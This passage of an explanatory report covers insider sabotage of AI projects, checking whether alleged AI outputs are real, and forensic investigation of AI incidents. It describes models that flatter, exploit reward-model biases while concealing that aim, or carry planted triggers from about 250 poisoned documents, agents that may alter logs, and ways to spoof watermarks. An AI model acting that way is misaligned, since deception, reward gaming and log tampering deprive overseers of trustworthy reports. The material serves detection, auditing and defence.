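Bhrigu's sabotage is proven, but its start date is uncertain, as is the four-month figure in the ByteDance case. Some of the faulty blots from December and January might have been Ames's own mistakes.

### Seventeen hours in Beijing

An engineer at an unnamed Beijing technology company did damage that was clearly deliberate. China's Supreme People's Procuratorate, the national prosecution authority, publicised the case in August 2026 as Beijing's first criminal case of destroying AI models.

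The engineer, surnamed Wang, worked in a department that made short dramas with AI. In the summer of 2024 the company moved the department's data to new servers and told staff three times that they would lose access to the old ones. All of them acknowledged the notice, but Wang's old login continued to work. On 3 September he used it to start deleting the files of another department, which was developing AI games, and went home. The deletion ran for more than 17 hours before maintenance staff noticed and stopped it. According to IT之家's *北京首例“破坏人工智能模型刑事案件”宣判* (2026), it affected about 89 terabytes, including the games department's own models for generating 3D objects and their training data. All of the games department's projects stopped.

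Wang said he had thought the data was useless. Prosecutors cited his messages to an acquaintance in the same line of work, for whom he had promised to run models secretly on the company's machines. *AI算法工程师做內鬼 17小时清空公司AI游戏89TB数据* (2026), in the Hong Kong newspaper 星岛头条, quotes one message, sent more than a month later, in which he said he would dare to do it again. Prosecutors concluded that he had been clearing storage space for this private work. The court sentenced him to five years and ten months in prison and ordered him to pay about 204,000 yuan. He lost his appeal in June 2026.

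The evidence proves that Wang deleted the files deliberately. It is harder to say whether this was sabotage, because he apparently had nothing against the games department and simply wanted its disk space. The messages were the main evidence that he had not made an honest mistake. Without them, a court would have seen a man deleting old files on a server that his own department had just left, and his excuse would have been fairly believable.

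### The Fremont memo

None of these cases involves proven framing, though Tesla claimed to have found an example in 2020. Al Prescott, its acting general counsel, told staff in a memo that an employee had "maliciously sabotaged" part of the factory in Fremont, California. He said the employee had tried to hide the sabotage, blamed a co-worker and attempted to destroy a company computer. The employee confessed after seeing "irrefutable evidence", and Tesla dismissed them. Production resumed within a few hours.

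If the memo is accurate, an insider caused a real failure and then tried to frame a colleague for it, but the attempt failed quickly because the company checked the accusation against other evidence.

But Prescott did not name the employee or describe the damage or the evidence. Input, a technology site that covered the memo after Bloomberg obtained it, reported that local police had not been contacted and that the memo mentioned no legal action. It was also sceptical because Tesla had earlier made false accusations against another worker, Martin Tripp. None of this disproves the memo. Companies often prefer to dismiss someone quietly, and a short stoppage may not be worth a trial. Both the sabotage and the framing remain allegations. The co-worker could probably say more than anyone outside Tesla, but no public account from them has appeared.

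### Two changes to Grok's instructions

xAI has also blamed unnamed employees, twice in 2025, for things its chatbot Grok said in public. Both explanations concern the system prompt, a set of standing instructions that a chatbot receives before it sees a user's question. Someone who can edit it can change a public product in minutes without retraining anything.

In February, users got Grok to display its instructions and found an instruction to ignore sources that said Elon Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, confirmed on X that it was real and attributed it to an employee who had worked at OpenAI and had not yet absorbed xAI's culture. He said the employee had meant to help, so by xAI's account the edit was unapproved but was not sabotage.

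The May edit, which caused the "white genocide" answers, is closer to an alleged case of a rogue insider, because xAI said that someone had bypassed its review. xAI published no log to support this, and no independent investigator confirmed it. The February line is proven to have existed, but the claim that either change was made without permission remains an allegation.

After the May incident, xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub, add checks so that no employee could change them without review, and set up a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

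xAI did publish the prompts, so when Grok posted antisemitic messages and praised Hitler in July 2025, readers could look up a recently added instruction not to shy away from "politically incorrect" claims and see when xAI removed it. xAI apologised and this time blamed an update that had been live for 16 hours, rather than a rogue employee.

The other two promises look weaker after July. The chatbot praised Hitler for sixteen hours, which is a long time for a monitoring team to let this continue. Either reviewers approved an instruction that helped to cause the behaviour, or the review did not cover the part of the system that changed. The review may still have stopped other unauthorised edits without the public knowing. A published prompt also can't show who approved it, so it would not have settled whether the employees in February and May had permission.

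### Poisoned training data

An insider could edit a model's system prompt, but anyone who can read the prompt can see the change. An insider could also tamper with the model's training data, where a change is much harder to see.

In October 2025 researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute published *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), on text that included poisoned documents. These documents were meant to make a model produce gibberish when a particular phrase appeared and behave normally otherwise. About 250 of them were enough at every size, although the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. For the largest models, 250 documents made up roughly 0.00016%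 of the training text.

The experiments are good evidence that, for this kind of attack and within this range of model sizes, an attacker does not need to control a fixed percentage of the data. Many people had assumed that an attacker would, which would make bigger models safer because the same percentage would mean many more documents.

The results are weaker evidence about frontier models. Those models have far more than 13 billion parameters, and the trend may not continue to that size. Gibberish is also a simple and harmless fault, and the researchers left open whether a similar number of documents could make a model write insecure code or drop its safety rules. Later training may also weaken the planted behaviour. The attacker still has to get the documents into the training set, which is a real obstacle for a stranger but less of one for an employee who helps to assemble the data.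 The experiment did not study insiders, and it is no evidence that anyone has done this to a commercial model.

### Motive, access and delay

Going by what they admitted or what courts accepted, none of the known culprits was trying to bring down a programme. Tian was angry with another intern, Bhrigu wanted to slow down one student, and Wang wanted storage space. An investigator who starts by looking for a rival company or a foreign state may overlook a quarrel between colleagues. However, the sample is biased because it includes only people who were caught, and someone with professional help and a larger aim would probably be harder to catch. A person with a small motive can also do a lot of damage, as happened in the games department.

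They did not need special access either. Tian and Bhrigu worked beside the people they harmed, and Wang used a login that his employer had forgotten to cancel. Access controls can prevent some of this, but a research group that shares machines, code and refrigerators can't lock everything away from its own members. Being colleagues also helped Tian and Bhrigu avoid suspicion. It was normal for Bhrigu to open that refrigerator, and nobody thought it odd that Tian came to meetings about failed training runs.

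The time it took to notice the sabotage ranged from hours to months. Tesla restored production within hours, and the Beijing company found the deletion the next day. At Michigan, about eleven weeks passed between the first strange blots and the smell of alcohol, and another seven before the police had a suspect. At ByteDance, the search took months if the colleagues are right. People notice sabotage quickly when it stops work, but if it only makes results worse, it can continue for as long as they keep finding innocent explanations. Poisoned data might take longer still to detect, since a model could pass every test that doesn't include the phrase that triggers the planted behaviour. Investigators have methods for tracing such behaviour, but they can use them only after someone has noticed it.

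Researchers can easily find innocent explanations for sabotage because they seldom know what the right result looks like. Unlike a factory manager, who knows that the line worked yesterday, a team training a new kind of video model has never seen it train successfully, so a disappointing run may mean that the idea is bad. Sabotage and carelessness can also have identical physical effects, since a dish with a switched label gives the same wrong answer whether the switch was malicious or accidental.

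Repeating an experiment is of limited help in telling sabotage from a bug, because a persistent bug will spoil every repeat and a saboteur who is still in the building can do the same. Ames and the ByteDance team made progress only when they found evidence that an ordinary fault would not leave, which was alcohol in a bottle for Ames and edits that no developer had reason to make for ByteDance. If Ames's saboteur had only switched labels, he might have left no such evidence, and she might have gone on thinking that she was bad at her job.

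## Checking whether an alleged AI output is real

Someone who receives a screenshot of an AI system saying something alarming often has no physical trace or login record to check it against. The words may never have appeared on a real system. If they did, a person may have typed them, or told the model what to say.

People suspected all of this on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that the entrepreneur Matt Schlicht launched in January 2026. Humans could watch, but only agents were supposed to post. Most ran on OpenClaw, an open-source agent framework. Within days, people were sharing screenshots in which agents seemed to claim consciousness, found a religion and look for ways to talk without human observers. Andrej Karpathy, a member of OpenAI's founding team, called it "genuinely the most incredible sci-fi takeoff-adjacent thing" he had seen recently (Field, 2026, *Humans are infiltrating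 the social network for AI bots*).

### Getting the original conversation

Anyone handed a screenshot should start by asking for the conversation itself. For a chatbot, this means a share link or an export from the user's account. For an agent, it means the log on the computer of the person who runs it. They should also ask for the exact time, the account and the model version, because later checks depend on them.

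Harlan Stewart, who works in communications at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, looked for the original posts behind the three most viral screenshots of Moltbook agents discussing private communication. According to his post on X, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *The Curious Case Of 'AI-Only' Social Platform Moltbook* (2026), one screenshot showed a post that did not exist, and the other two came from agents linked to people marketing AI messaging apps.

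A missing post is not conclusive, since somebody may have deleted it. Even the original page on Moltbook could have been altered. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* describes how the security company found a key in the site's public code that let anyone read and change the whole database. Its researchers rewrote a live post to demonstrate the problem. Moltbook closed the hole in the early hours of 1 February, so a page from before then is better evidence than a screenshot but doesn't establish what the agent originally posted.

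A fake image can also make a real event look like a hoax. After source code for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, leaked in March 2026, a post on X showed what looked like part of an entry on Claude's blog, cut off mid-sentence. Lead Stories' *Leak of Anthropic's "Claude Code" Source Code* (2026) rejected the idea that the leak was an April Fools' prank. The fact-checkers could not find a source for the text or the image, so they asked Anthropic, which confirmed that the leak was real and blamed human error. Anthropic's answer is fairly credible because it was embarrassing to admit, whereas a company's denial of an embarrassing output is less credible.

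### Context, records and reproduction

The investigator then needs everything the model read before it answered, including earlier messages, uploaded files and any instructions that the user never saw. *When Agents Talk* (2026) explains that people wrote configuration files to set the beliefs, personality and posting rules of agents on Moltbook. The Daily Dot's *Is Moltbook, the social network for AI agents, actually real?* covers a user who directed his bot to post a plan to "overthrow humanity" and published evidence that he had done so, although that evidence was itself a set of screenshots.

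Hidden instructions can be innocent. David Holtz of Columbia Business School noticed that agents often wrote about "my human", a phrase with no parallel on human social media. Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, traced the phrase to Moltbook's own setup file, which included a suggestion that agents share something they had helped their human with that day.

In *Behind the Prompt*, Zerhoudi, Granitzer and colleagues (2026) conjecture that nobody can tell from a single post whether an agent acted by itself. They argue that for any post an agent might write unprompted, its operator could have written a private instruction that produces the same text at the same time. One exception is a reply that comes too soon after a news event for a human to have written an instruction, which suggests autonomy. A slow reply is not evidence either way. The argument seems right for people who can see only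 the post, but access to the agent's instructions could partly solve the problem.

The next step is to match the output to the provider's records. For a Moltbook post, the relevant records are those of the company whose model supposedly wrote the text, because Moltbook recorded only what arrived. Wiz found that the site had no way to check whether an "agent" was an AI or a person with a script. Jamieson O'Reilly, a hacker who tested the site, told Field that posts came through an API, a channel for software to submit data, "so who knows what generated it before it got there". An account's name is also weak evidence, since O'Reilly registered a verified account in the name of the chatbot Grok. Wiz and Li both worked with data from Moltbook, but a model company's log showing the same text sent to the operator's account just before the post appeared would have been much better evidence that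 a model wrote it.

An investigator who has the full input can run it again on the same model version. Chatbots choose their words partly at random, so one attempt is not enough. If the alarming answer appears in 3 runs out of 100, the screenshot is believable, but it could still be fabricated, because the runs show only that the model can produce such an answer. If the answer never appears in 100 runs, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%, at 95% confidence. Failing to reproduce the answer is even weaker evidence of a fake if the provider has changed the system since, as Google had with AI Overviews.

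### Signs of a human author

Li used the timing of posts to look for human authors. OpenClaw agents wake on a schedule, which on Moltbook meant every four hours or more. An agent left alone should therefore post at regular intervals, and the intervals should become less regular if a person tells it to post right away. Li measured this with the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of the gaps between posts divided by their average length. For example, an agent with an average gap of four hours and a standard deviation of one hour scores 0.25.

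Li classed accounts scoring below 0.5 as autonomous and those scoring above 1.0 as human-influenced. Of the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3% were autonomous by this test and 54.8% were human-influenced. Li then looked for the first account to raise each of six viral themes, including consciousness, the religion and hostility to humanity. None of these themes started with a clearly autonomous agent.

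This is suggestive but weak evidence, because Li had no accounts with known operators against which to check the labels. Irregular posting has other causes. *Autoreflection* (2026) points out that an agent may wake early because somebody mentioned it, or miss a turn because its owner's laptop was off. Regular posting doesn't establish autonomy either. *Mind Viruses* (2026) examined a message that asked agents to keep copying it into their own posts and seemed to be spreading by itself. Seven accounts posting in step, probably all run by one person, had produced the great majority of the copies. A few other agents obeyed the message, but they stopped when the seven accounts did.

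Li relied mainly on a 44-hour shutdown of Moltbook to validate the method. Owners had to log their agents in again when the site restarted. Li reports in one passage that the human-influenced accounts returned first, and in another that the scheduled agents did because they needed no manual work. Li counts both as support, but the shutdown doesn't really test the method if either order of return would support it.

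We know that humans could post as agents on Moltbook because Wiz showed how open the site was, and Moltbook's team accepted its findings and fixed the hole. It is less certain who wrote particular posts. Business Today (2026) quotes MIT Technology Review as reporting that a post Karpathy shared "was written by a human pretending to be a bot". The quoted sentence doesn't include the writer's name or how this was discovered, so the claim is still alleged. Stewart linked two other posts to app marketers, which reveals a motive but doesn't establish who wrote them. Nobody seems to have verified Peter Girnus's announcement that he had been posing as an agent, and a confession on social media needs the same checks as a screenshot.

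Stewart told the press that Moltbook was probably a mixture of human writing, AI writing, and AI writing on a theme that a human had chosen (Fortune, 2026). Nobody has established the proportions. Some sceptics went further. Cobus Greyling of the software company Kore.ai said that nothing there happens "without explicit human direction", in an article that Schneier (2026) quotes in *On Moltbook*. That is probably too strong, since someone who gives an agent a personality and leaves it running for a week has not directed each post. *Autoreflection* describes three early agents and argues that no human could plausibly have kept up their activity.

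The viral posts are therefore poor evidence of an AI conspiracy, but they are also poor evidence that agents never write such things unprompted.

### Watermarks

A provider can make its model's text easier to recognise by adding a statistical watermark. In the best-known scheme, which Kirchenbauer and colleagues published in 2023, the software uses a secret key to sort the model's vocabulary into a "green" list and a "red" list before each word. It then makes the green words slightly more likely. The lists keep changing, so a reader notices nothing odd, but a detector with the key can count the green words and calculate

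z = (s − γT) / √(Tγ(1−γ))

Here T is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) that the detector examines, s is the number of those that are green, and γ is the share of the vocabulary on the green list. Unmarked text should contain about γT green tokens, and the bottom of the fraction is the standard deviation of the green count in such text. So z measures how many standard deviations s lies above the count expected by chance.

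Suppose a detector examines 200 tokens, a quarter of the vocabulary is green, and 90 of the tokens are green. Chance would give about 50. The excess is 40 and the standard deviation is √37.5, or about 6.1, so z is about 6.5. Unmarked text would score this high less than once in a hundred million times.

The calculation practically rules out coincidence but not imitation, so it shows that the text carries the watermark, not that the model wrote it. In 2024, Jovanović, Staab and Vechev studied how well an outsider who had seen enough watermarked text could produce new text that passed the detector, which researchers call spoofing. *RLSpoofer* (2026) reports a 62.0% success rate against one watermark, compared with 6.0% for an earlier method. *DITTO* (2025) notes that spoofing causes detectors to attribute text to the wrong model. Someone trying to frame a developer could therefore use the developer's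 own detector as evidence against it.

Some watermark designs resist forgery better. In one test of *StealthInk* (2025), the detector accepted only 29% of forged texts as watermarked. But at the settings used, it also accepted almost 10% of unmarked texts, which would be far too lenient for accusing anyone. These percentages can't be used to rank the watermarks, because the studies used different models and tests. *MarkSec* (2026) found that even the ranking of attacks changes with the definition of success.

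A genuine watermark can also survive dishonest editing. *A Reinforcement Learning Framework for Robust and Secure LLM Watermarking* (2025) describes earlier work in which small changes reversed the meaning of a watermarked text, or added hate speech to it, and the detector still recognised the watermark. Even with a positive result, an investigator therefore needs the original conversation.

### Signed outputs and replay checks

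A digital signature is stricter than a watermark. The provider keeps a secret key and publishes a matching public one. Its software uses the secret key to compute a short code from the exact text, and anyone can check that code with the public key. The check fails if somebody changes even a single character.

A valid signature proves that someone with the secret key signed exactly this text, but an insider who can use the key could sign text that no model wrote. The signature also covers only what the provider included, so a contrived test can carry a valid signature if the signed record contains the answer but not the hidden instructions. A useful record would include the whole input, the model version and the time.

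*TensorCommitments* (2026) applies cryptography to the model's computation as well. It aims to detect whether a server has secretly altered the model's weights, its internal values or the prompt, as long as the attacker can't break the cryptography. That would catch some tampering that an ordinary signature misses.

A replay check runs the same model on the same input and compares the new output with the alleged one. The two can match exactly if the conditions are the same. *Tractable Asymmetric Verification for Large Language Models via Deterministic Replicability* (2025) lists the software, the type of chip and the random seed (the number that fixes the model's "random" choices) among the conditions. A person inventing a long answer by hand would have almost no chance of making the same choices as the model, so an exact match is very strong evidence that the text came from that model and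 that input. It does not show who wrote the input or when, and somebody may have generated the answer in order to make the accusation.

A replay sometimes differs from the original output even when nobody has faked anything. *LLM-42* (2026) traces this to rounding. Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. Suppose a computer keeps only three digits. If it adds 0.4 to 100, it rounds the result back to 100, and adding another 0.4 still leaves 100. But if it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and then 100.8, which it rounds to 101. Real computers keep many more digits, but a model performs a huge number of additions, and their order can depend on how many other users' requests the server is processing.

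These tiny differences change the chosen word only when two possible next words are almost tied. *MarginGate* (2026) found that such changes were rare, and that rechecking only the near-ties was enough to get identical outputs. These were 18.56% of the steps on one model and 15.05% on another. The paper tested only models that always pick the most probable word, whereas chatbots usually pick with some randomness.

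A single different word can change the rest of an answer, so comparing two complete answers by eye can make a genuine transcript look fake. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) describes a fairer method. The checker gives the model the input and the claimed answer, then checks which word it would have generated at each position with the recorded seed. If two words were almost equally likely and the model now produces the other one, that causes only one mismatch.

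*DiFR* (2025) tested whether a replay could detect a provider secretly running a cheaper version of a model, with its numbers rounded to 4 bits. The method achieved an AUC above 0.999 within 300 tokens. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen altered run looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one, so the method separated the two almost perfectly. AUC doesn't give the false alarm rate, which depends on how many mismatches the checker tolerates. If a threshold wrongly flagged one genuine output in 1,000, an investigator with a single disputed transcript could accept that risk, but a company checking a million genuine outputs would get about 1,000 false alarms.

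*DiFR* tested altered models and simulated bugs, not forged transcripts. A wholly invented answer should be easier to catch than a real answer with one altered sentence, because it would contain many more words the model would not have chosen. Most of the altered answer would match, so the investigator should look at where the mismatches fall as well as how many there are.

All of this requires the seed and the settings, which a screenshot doesn't contain. Without the seed, an investigator can still calculate how likely the model was to produce the claimed words, but a low probability doesn't rule out that it did.

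### Outputs that a provider denies

A provider that denies an output has to prove that its model never produced it. It can sometimes prove that a detail is wrong, for instance that the model named in a screenshot had not been released on the date shown. It can make a stronger case if the accuser shares an export of the conversation. If the export matches the provider's log but differs from the screenshot, the screenshot is almost certainly false, because the accuser and the provider have opposed interests and are unlikely to have colluded.

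Often the provider can say only that it searched its logs and found no match. This is some evidence that the output is fake if the accuser has named the account and the minute. But the provider may have deleted old conversations under its normal privacy rules, or the exchange may have taken place under another account or on a partner company's servers. If the model's weights are public, anyone can run a copy, and the developer has no log of that copy's output.

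A missing watermark or signature is evidence that an output is fake only if the provider was marking or signing every output at the time. Even then, people can remove a watermark from existing text, as *MarkSec* notes, or copy out an answer without its signature. The provider could also replay the alleged prompt and show that its model gives the answer a very low probability. A sceptic could reasonably ask whether the provider used the same model, and whether the alleged prompt left out instructions that would have made the answer likely.

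A more basic weakness of the provider's logs is that the provider writes them, stores them and can change them. If a log has no matching entry, an outsider can't tell whether the entry never existed or somebody removed it. Tamper-evident logs would help by revealing later changes, but they can't reveal an entry that was false or missing from the start. The provider also needs to have given an outside party a way to check the logs before the dispute began, because a signature or log it creates after the accusation proves very little about the day in question.

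The accuser can often show more easily whether the output is real by logging in and opening the conversation in front of an independent examiner. Refusing to do this doesn't prove forgery, because the conversation may contain private material or reveal a confidential source. But if the accuser won't open the account and the provider won't share its logs, the output's authenticity remains in dispute.

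## Preserving the records and tracing the cause

Most of the evidence about an AI incident is on the developer's own machines, where well-meaning staff can destroy it within an hour. In the invented example, somebody used an engineer's account to change a sandbox's configuration, and forty minutes later the agent inside sent data to an outside server. Staff would naturally want to restore the old configuration and restart everything, which would stop the leak but also wipe the machine's memory and overwrite the settings that an investigator most needs to see.

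### The first few hours

The company has to stop further harm without switching anything off. The *Guide to Integrating Forensic Techniques into Incident Response*, from the US standards agency NIST, lists ways to contain a system, from unplugging network cables to shutting the machine down. Brezinski and Killalea (2002), in *Guidelines for Evidence Collection and Archiving*, advise against a shutdown until the evidence is safe, because it can destroy a lot of evidence and an attacker may have altered the shutdown scripts to destroy more. They also warn that cutting the network connection can trigger a program that erases evidence. In the example, the company should probably accept that risk, since data may still be leaving. It can block the sandbox's outgoing traffic, suspend the agent and leave the machine running.

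Next, staff should copy whatever will vanish soonest and leave analysis until the copying is done. Brezinski and Killalea's order runs from the processor's cache through memory and running processes to temporary files, disks and finally archives. For an agent, the most perishable item is often its context, the text the model was working from when it acted. In *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), which is based on input from 23 experts, Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues warn that a manipulated context may exist only briefly and leave no trace.

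The company should then freeze everything that determines how the agent behaves: the model's weights, its system prompt, the random seed and other settings, the scaffolding (the code that connects a model to its tools) and the sandbox configuration as it stood that night. It should also suspend automatic deletion. Investigators compute a short digital fingerprint of each original and each copy to check that they match, then work only on the copies.

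Access records come next. Login records can show which device logged in to the engineer's account, and code-review records show whether anyone approved the change. Door-badge records and camera footage may show where she was. Some of these records belong to other parties, and NIST notes that getting an internet provider's records typically requires a court order.

Investigators also need to check every machine's clock. Suppose the configuration server recorded the change at 1:10 a.m. and the firewall recorded the transfer at 1:50. If the firewall's clock was 45 minutes fast, the transfer really happened at 1:05, before the change, so the change can't have caused it.

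From the start, somebody has to keep a chain of custody, which is a record of who found each item of evidence and when, who has held it since, how they stored it and when they passed it on. NIST suggests making one person the evidence custodian, with sole responsibility for labelling items and recording what anyone did to collect them. The company will need this record if someone accuses it of forging its own logs.

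### Who should not handle the evidence

Anyone whose account is implicated must stay away from the evidence, however much their colleagues trust them. If the engineer did tamper, she could delete the proof. If she didn't, she has even more reason to stay away, because people will doubt a log that clears her if she copied it herself, and they will blame her for any gap in it. She can still help by giving an early account of what she did and by naming records that the custodian should collect.

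Someone under suspicion shouldn't hear what investigators plan to examine next, as Tian Keyu could have at ByteDance if he sat in on the debugging meetings. An administrator who could have made the change shouldn't collect the logs, and neither should a manager who would have to answer for the missing review. If that leaves nobody, as it may in a small company, an outside firm should copy the logs.

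The agent's own account of the incident may be unreliable too. Pustozerova and colleagues point out that a compromised agent may alter logs to hide malicious activity, and they warn that attackers could exploit agents that help to file or analyse incident reports. Until the company knows what happened, the suspect agent should have no access to the logs, and another copy of the same model should not write the only summary of them.

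### What an AI incident needs on record

A firewall log can show that data left the building, but not why the agent sent it. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, divide the possible causes into the system (its training, system prompt or scaffolding), the context (the task, tools and information it had) and the agent's own errors in handling the task. They then work out which records would test each one. Pustozerova and colleagues later extended the list for attacks on agents, adding changes to an agent's memory and the chain of people and agents who passed a task to it. The two papers together suggest keeping at least these records:

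| Record | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|
| The whole input: system prompt, user's prompts, files, web pages, tool results | Whether somebody told the agent to do it |
| The model's written reasoning, answers and actions | Where it departed from its task |
| Each tool call, with its arguments, response and tool version | What the agent actually did |
| Everything the agent read from or wrote to its memory | Whether someone planted an instruction earlier |
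| The delegation chain, identities and login tokens | On whose behalf, and with whose permissions, it acted |
| Messages between agents | Whether another agent started it |
| Exact model version, settings and random seed | Whether the incident happens again in a rerun |
| Change logs for training data, training methods and scaffolding | What had changed since the agent last behaved properly |
| Timestamps and session identifiers | How these records fit with logins and door badges |

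Ezell and colleagues note that a model's written reasoning does not always match the reasoning that produced its output, so a transcript in which the agent seems to plan an escape is not conclusive evidence that it planned one. An agent may also act with more or less independence than its designers intended. If the design required a person to approve every upload, investigators have to find out whether anybody did so that night.

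Many of these records won't exist unless someone decided in advance to keep them. Ezell and colleagues reported in 2025 that Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and that approved customers could arrange for no storage. The EU's AI Act sets a minimum of six months for the logs it covers, but Pustozerova and colleagues warn that this may run out before anyone recognises a compromise that an attacker built up gradually. At ByteDance, according to Tian's former colleagues, the team spent months looking for an ordinary fault before it found the strange edits. With a 30-day limit, the team would have lost the early evidence before it knew what to look for.

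### Logs that reveal later changes

A company that has kept its logs may still have to show that nobody edited them. Tamper-evident logs use hashes to make this possible. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length, called a hash. The same file always gives the same hash, but changing a single character gives a completely different one. If the hash function is good, nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash.

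A chain of hashes protects the order of the entries as well as their wording. The software hashes the first entry, then hashes the second entry together with the first hash, and so on:

h₁ = H(entry 1)
h₂ = H(h₁, entry 2)
h₃ = H(h₂, entry 3)

If somebody alters entry 2, h₂ and every later hash change. Anyone who kept a copy of the last hash can detect the alteration. *NovaFabric* (2026), which applies such methods to AI agents, traces the idea to Haber and Stornetta's work on time-stamping.

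Checking one entry in a hash chain against the last hash requires every later entry. That is slow in a log with a million entries, and the company may not want to show an outsider everything its staff have done since.

A Merkle tree avoids both problems. In a log with eight entries, A to H, the software hashes each entry, then hashes the results in pairs (A with B, C with D and so on), which leaves four hashes. It pairs those to get two, and pairs the two to get a single root hash. To prove that C is in the log without revealing the other seven entries, the company hands over C and three hashes: the hash of D, the combined hash of A and B, and the combined hash of E to H. The checker hashes C, combines the result with each of the three in turn, and should get the root hash.

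Doubling the size of the log adds only one hash to the proof, so a log of eight entries (2³) takes three hashes and a log of a million (just under 2²⁰) takes about 20. *Right to History* (2026) cites work by Crosby and Wallach in which 3 kilobytes of proof were enough for a log of 80 million events.

Hashes still can't reveal an entry that was false when written or an event that never reached the log. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), a logging system for AI agents, explicitly excludes completeness from its goals. In the example, a tamper-evident log could show that the entry naming the engineer's account hasn't been altered since that night, but not who was using the account.

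The log's owner can also change an old entry, recompute every hash and present the new root as the original. Forwarding logs to a secure central server, as NIST recommends, protects them from the people whose actions they record but not from whoever runs the server. To rule out a rebuilt log, someone outside the owner's control must hold dated copies of the root.

Those copies have to be frequent. If the company sends its root once a day at noon, someone who controls the log has until the next noon to rewrite all of the night's entries, including the configuration change and the transfer. If it sends the root every five minutes, that person can rewrite at most five minutes of entries. The outsider should also check that each new root extends the last one, because otherwise the company could show different histories to different people.

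### Searching for the change

Once the records are safe, investigators can look for the change that caused the behaviour. They can start by listing every difference between the last version known to behave properly and the first known to misbehave, then examine any that nobody can explain, such as the strange edits at ByteDance.

There are often too many differences to read. If the changes have a known order, investigators can narrow them down by halves. Suppose 1,024 changes separate a good version from a bad one, and a single change is responsible. Investigators build the version with the first 512 changes and test it. If it misbehaves, the cause is among those 512; otherwise it is among the rest. Each further test halves the remaining candidates, so ten tests in total leave one change.

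Ten tests are enough only if each result is reliable. A model's outputs vary at random, so a faulty version that misbehaves in 3% of runs will pass a test of 100 runs about 5% of the time. One such miss sends the rest of the search into the wrong half. In the worst case, where all ten tests fall on faulty versions, the chance of avoiding a miss is only about 61%. Raising it to 95% takes about 174 runs per test. If the good version also misbehaves occasionally, investigators have to compare two rates, which takes even more runs.

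When changes interact, the search can lead investigators to the wrong person. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o excessively flattering. Ezell and colleagues quote the company's explanation that changes which had each looked beneficial alone may have caused the problem together. Suppose a fault requires both change 200 and change 700. The search will end at change 700, where the fault first appears. The author of change 700 will then look responsible, although change 200 contributed just as much. To check for this, investigators can add change 700 by itself to the original good version. If the fault doesn't appear, an earlier change must have played a part.

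How much work a test takes depends on what changed. Rebuilding a sandbox configuration may take minutes, but testing a change to the training data can mean training a model again. Saved checkpoints, which are copies of the model made during training, avoid much of this retraining. Suppose the 1,024 changes are successive batches of training data and the developer saved a checkpoint after every 64. Four tests on these checkpoints find the 64 batches during which the fault appeared, without any new training. The developer can then restart from the last good checkpoint and repeat those 64 batches, a sixteenth of the training, saving the model after each one. Six more tests on these saved models find the batch where the fault appeared.

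Even a sixteenth is very expensive for a frontier model. The repeat may also differ slightly from the original run, because the rounding differences that affect replayed outputs affect training too.

### Tracing poisoned data

Searching batch by batch works poorly if the poisoned documents are spread out. In experiments by Anthropic and its partners, about 250 documents were enough to plant a fault in a model, and somebody could scatter that many through the whole training text. The fault might then build up gradually across many batches. In that case, investigators have to remove suspect documents and retrain to see whether the behaviour disappears. They can save time by removing documents in groups, such as everything from one supplier, but if two suppliers each delivered enough poison to cause the fault, the behaviour will remain when only one supplier's documents are removed.

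*Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (2024) describes two methods for choosing which training data to remove. Both need a known failure to start from, in the form of an input the model has misclassified. One method repeatedly clusters and prunes the training examples until it has isolated the harmful ones. The other estimates how much each example influenced the error. Both performed worse when the training data was unbalanced.

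*Localize-and-Detect* (2026) proposes a method for finding which task somebody poisoned in a fine-tuned model, without needing the training data. The method compares the next words that the model considers likely with those that its base model, the version before fine-tuning, considers likely. The investigator has to supply a list of candidate tasks, and the method assumes that the poisoned task is on it.

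### How well auditors find planted behaviour

Someone has to notice a behaviour before anyone can trace its cause. To find out how often auditors would notice, researchers have planted behaviours and asked others to find them.

In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues ran an "auditing game". A red team trained a language model to exploit known biases in a reward model, which scores a model's answers during training, and not to reveal this objective. Four blue teams who didn't know the objective then examined the model, and Marks and colleagues reported that three of them identified the objective. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, says that the teams used techniques including behavioural tests, analysis of the training data and interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal workings. It adds that success relied heavily on samples of the training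 data.

The team that failed had neither the training data nor the model's weights. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) describes the team as limited to API access, so it could only send the model questions and read the answers. A single failure can't show whether the team needed the data or the weights more. Questioning the model directly would probably not have been enough, since in *Split Personality Training* (2026) a replica's rate of admitting to exploiting the scorer was 0% under baseline questioning.

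Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested many more models in *AuditBench*. They built 56, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattery or a secret loyalty to one country, and trained them not to admit it. An AI agent audited each model 16 times with each set of tools, and an audit succeeded if any of the agent's ten final guesses was right. With ordinary chat, 35.5% of audits succeeded. With the best tool, which had a second model write varied passages for the audited model to continue, 58.0% did. The gains were mostly in models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it. They largely disappeared in models that had learned from example conversations and had the stronger training against disclosure.

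These rates may overstate how well the auditor would do in a real investigation. The agent knew there was something to find, which a real investigator would not, and listing ten possible faults, only one of them right, does not establish the cause. On the other hand, the agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, and a stronger model or a team of experts with access to the training data might do better.

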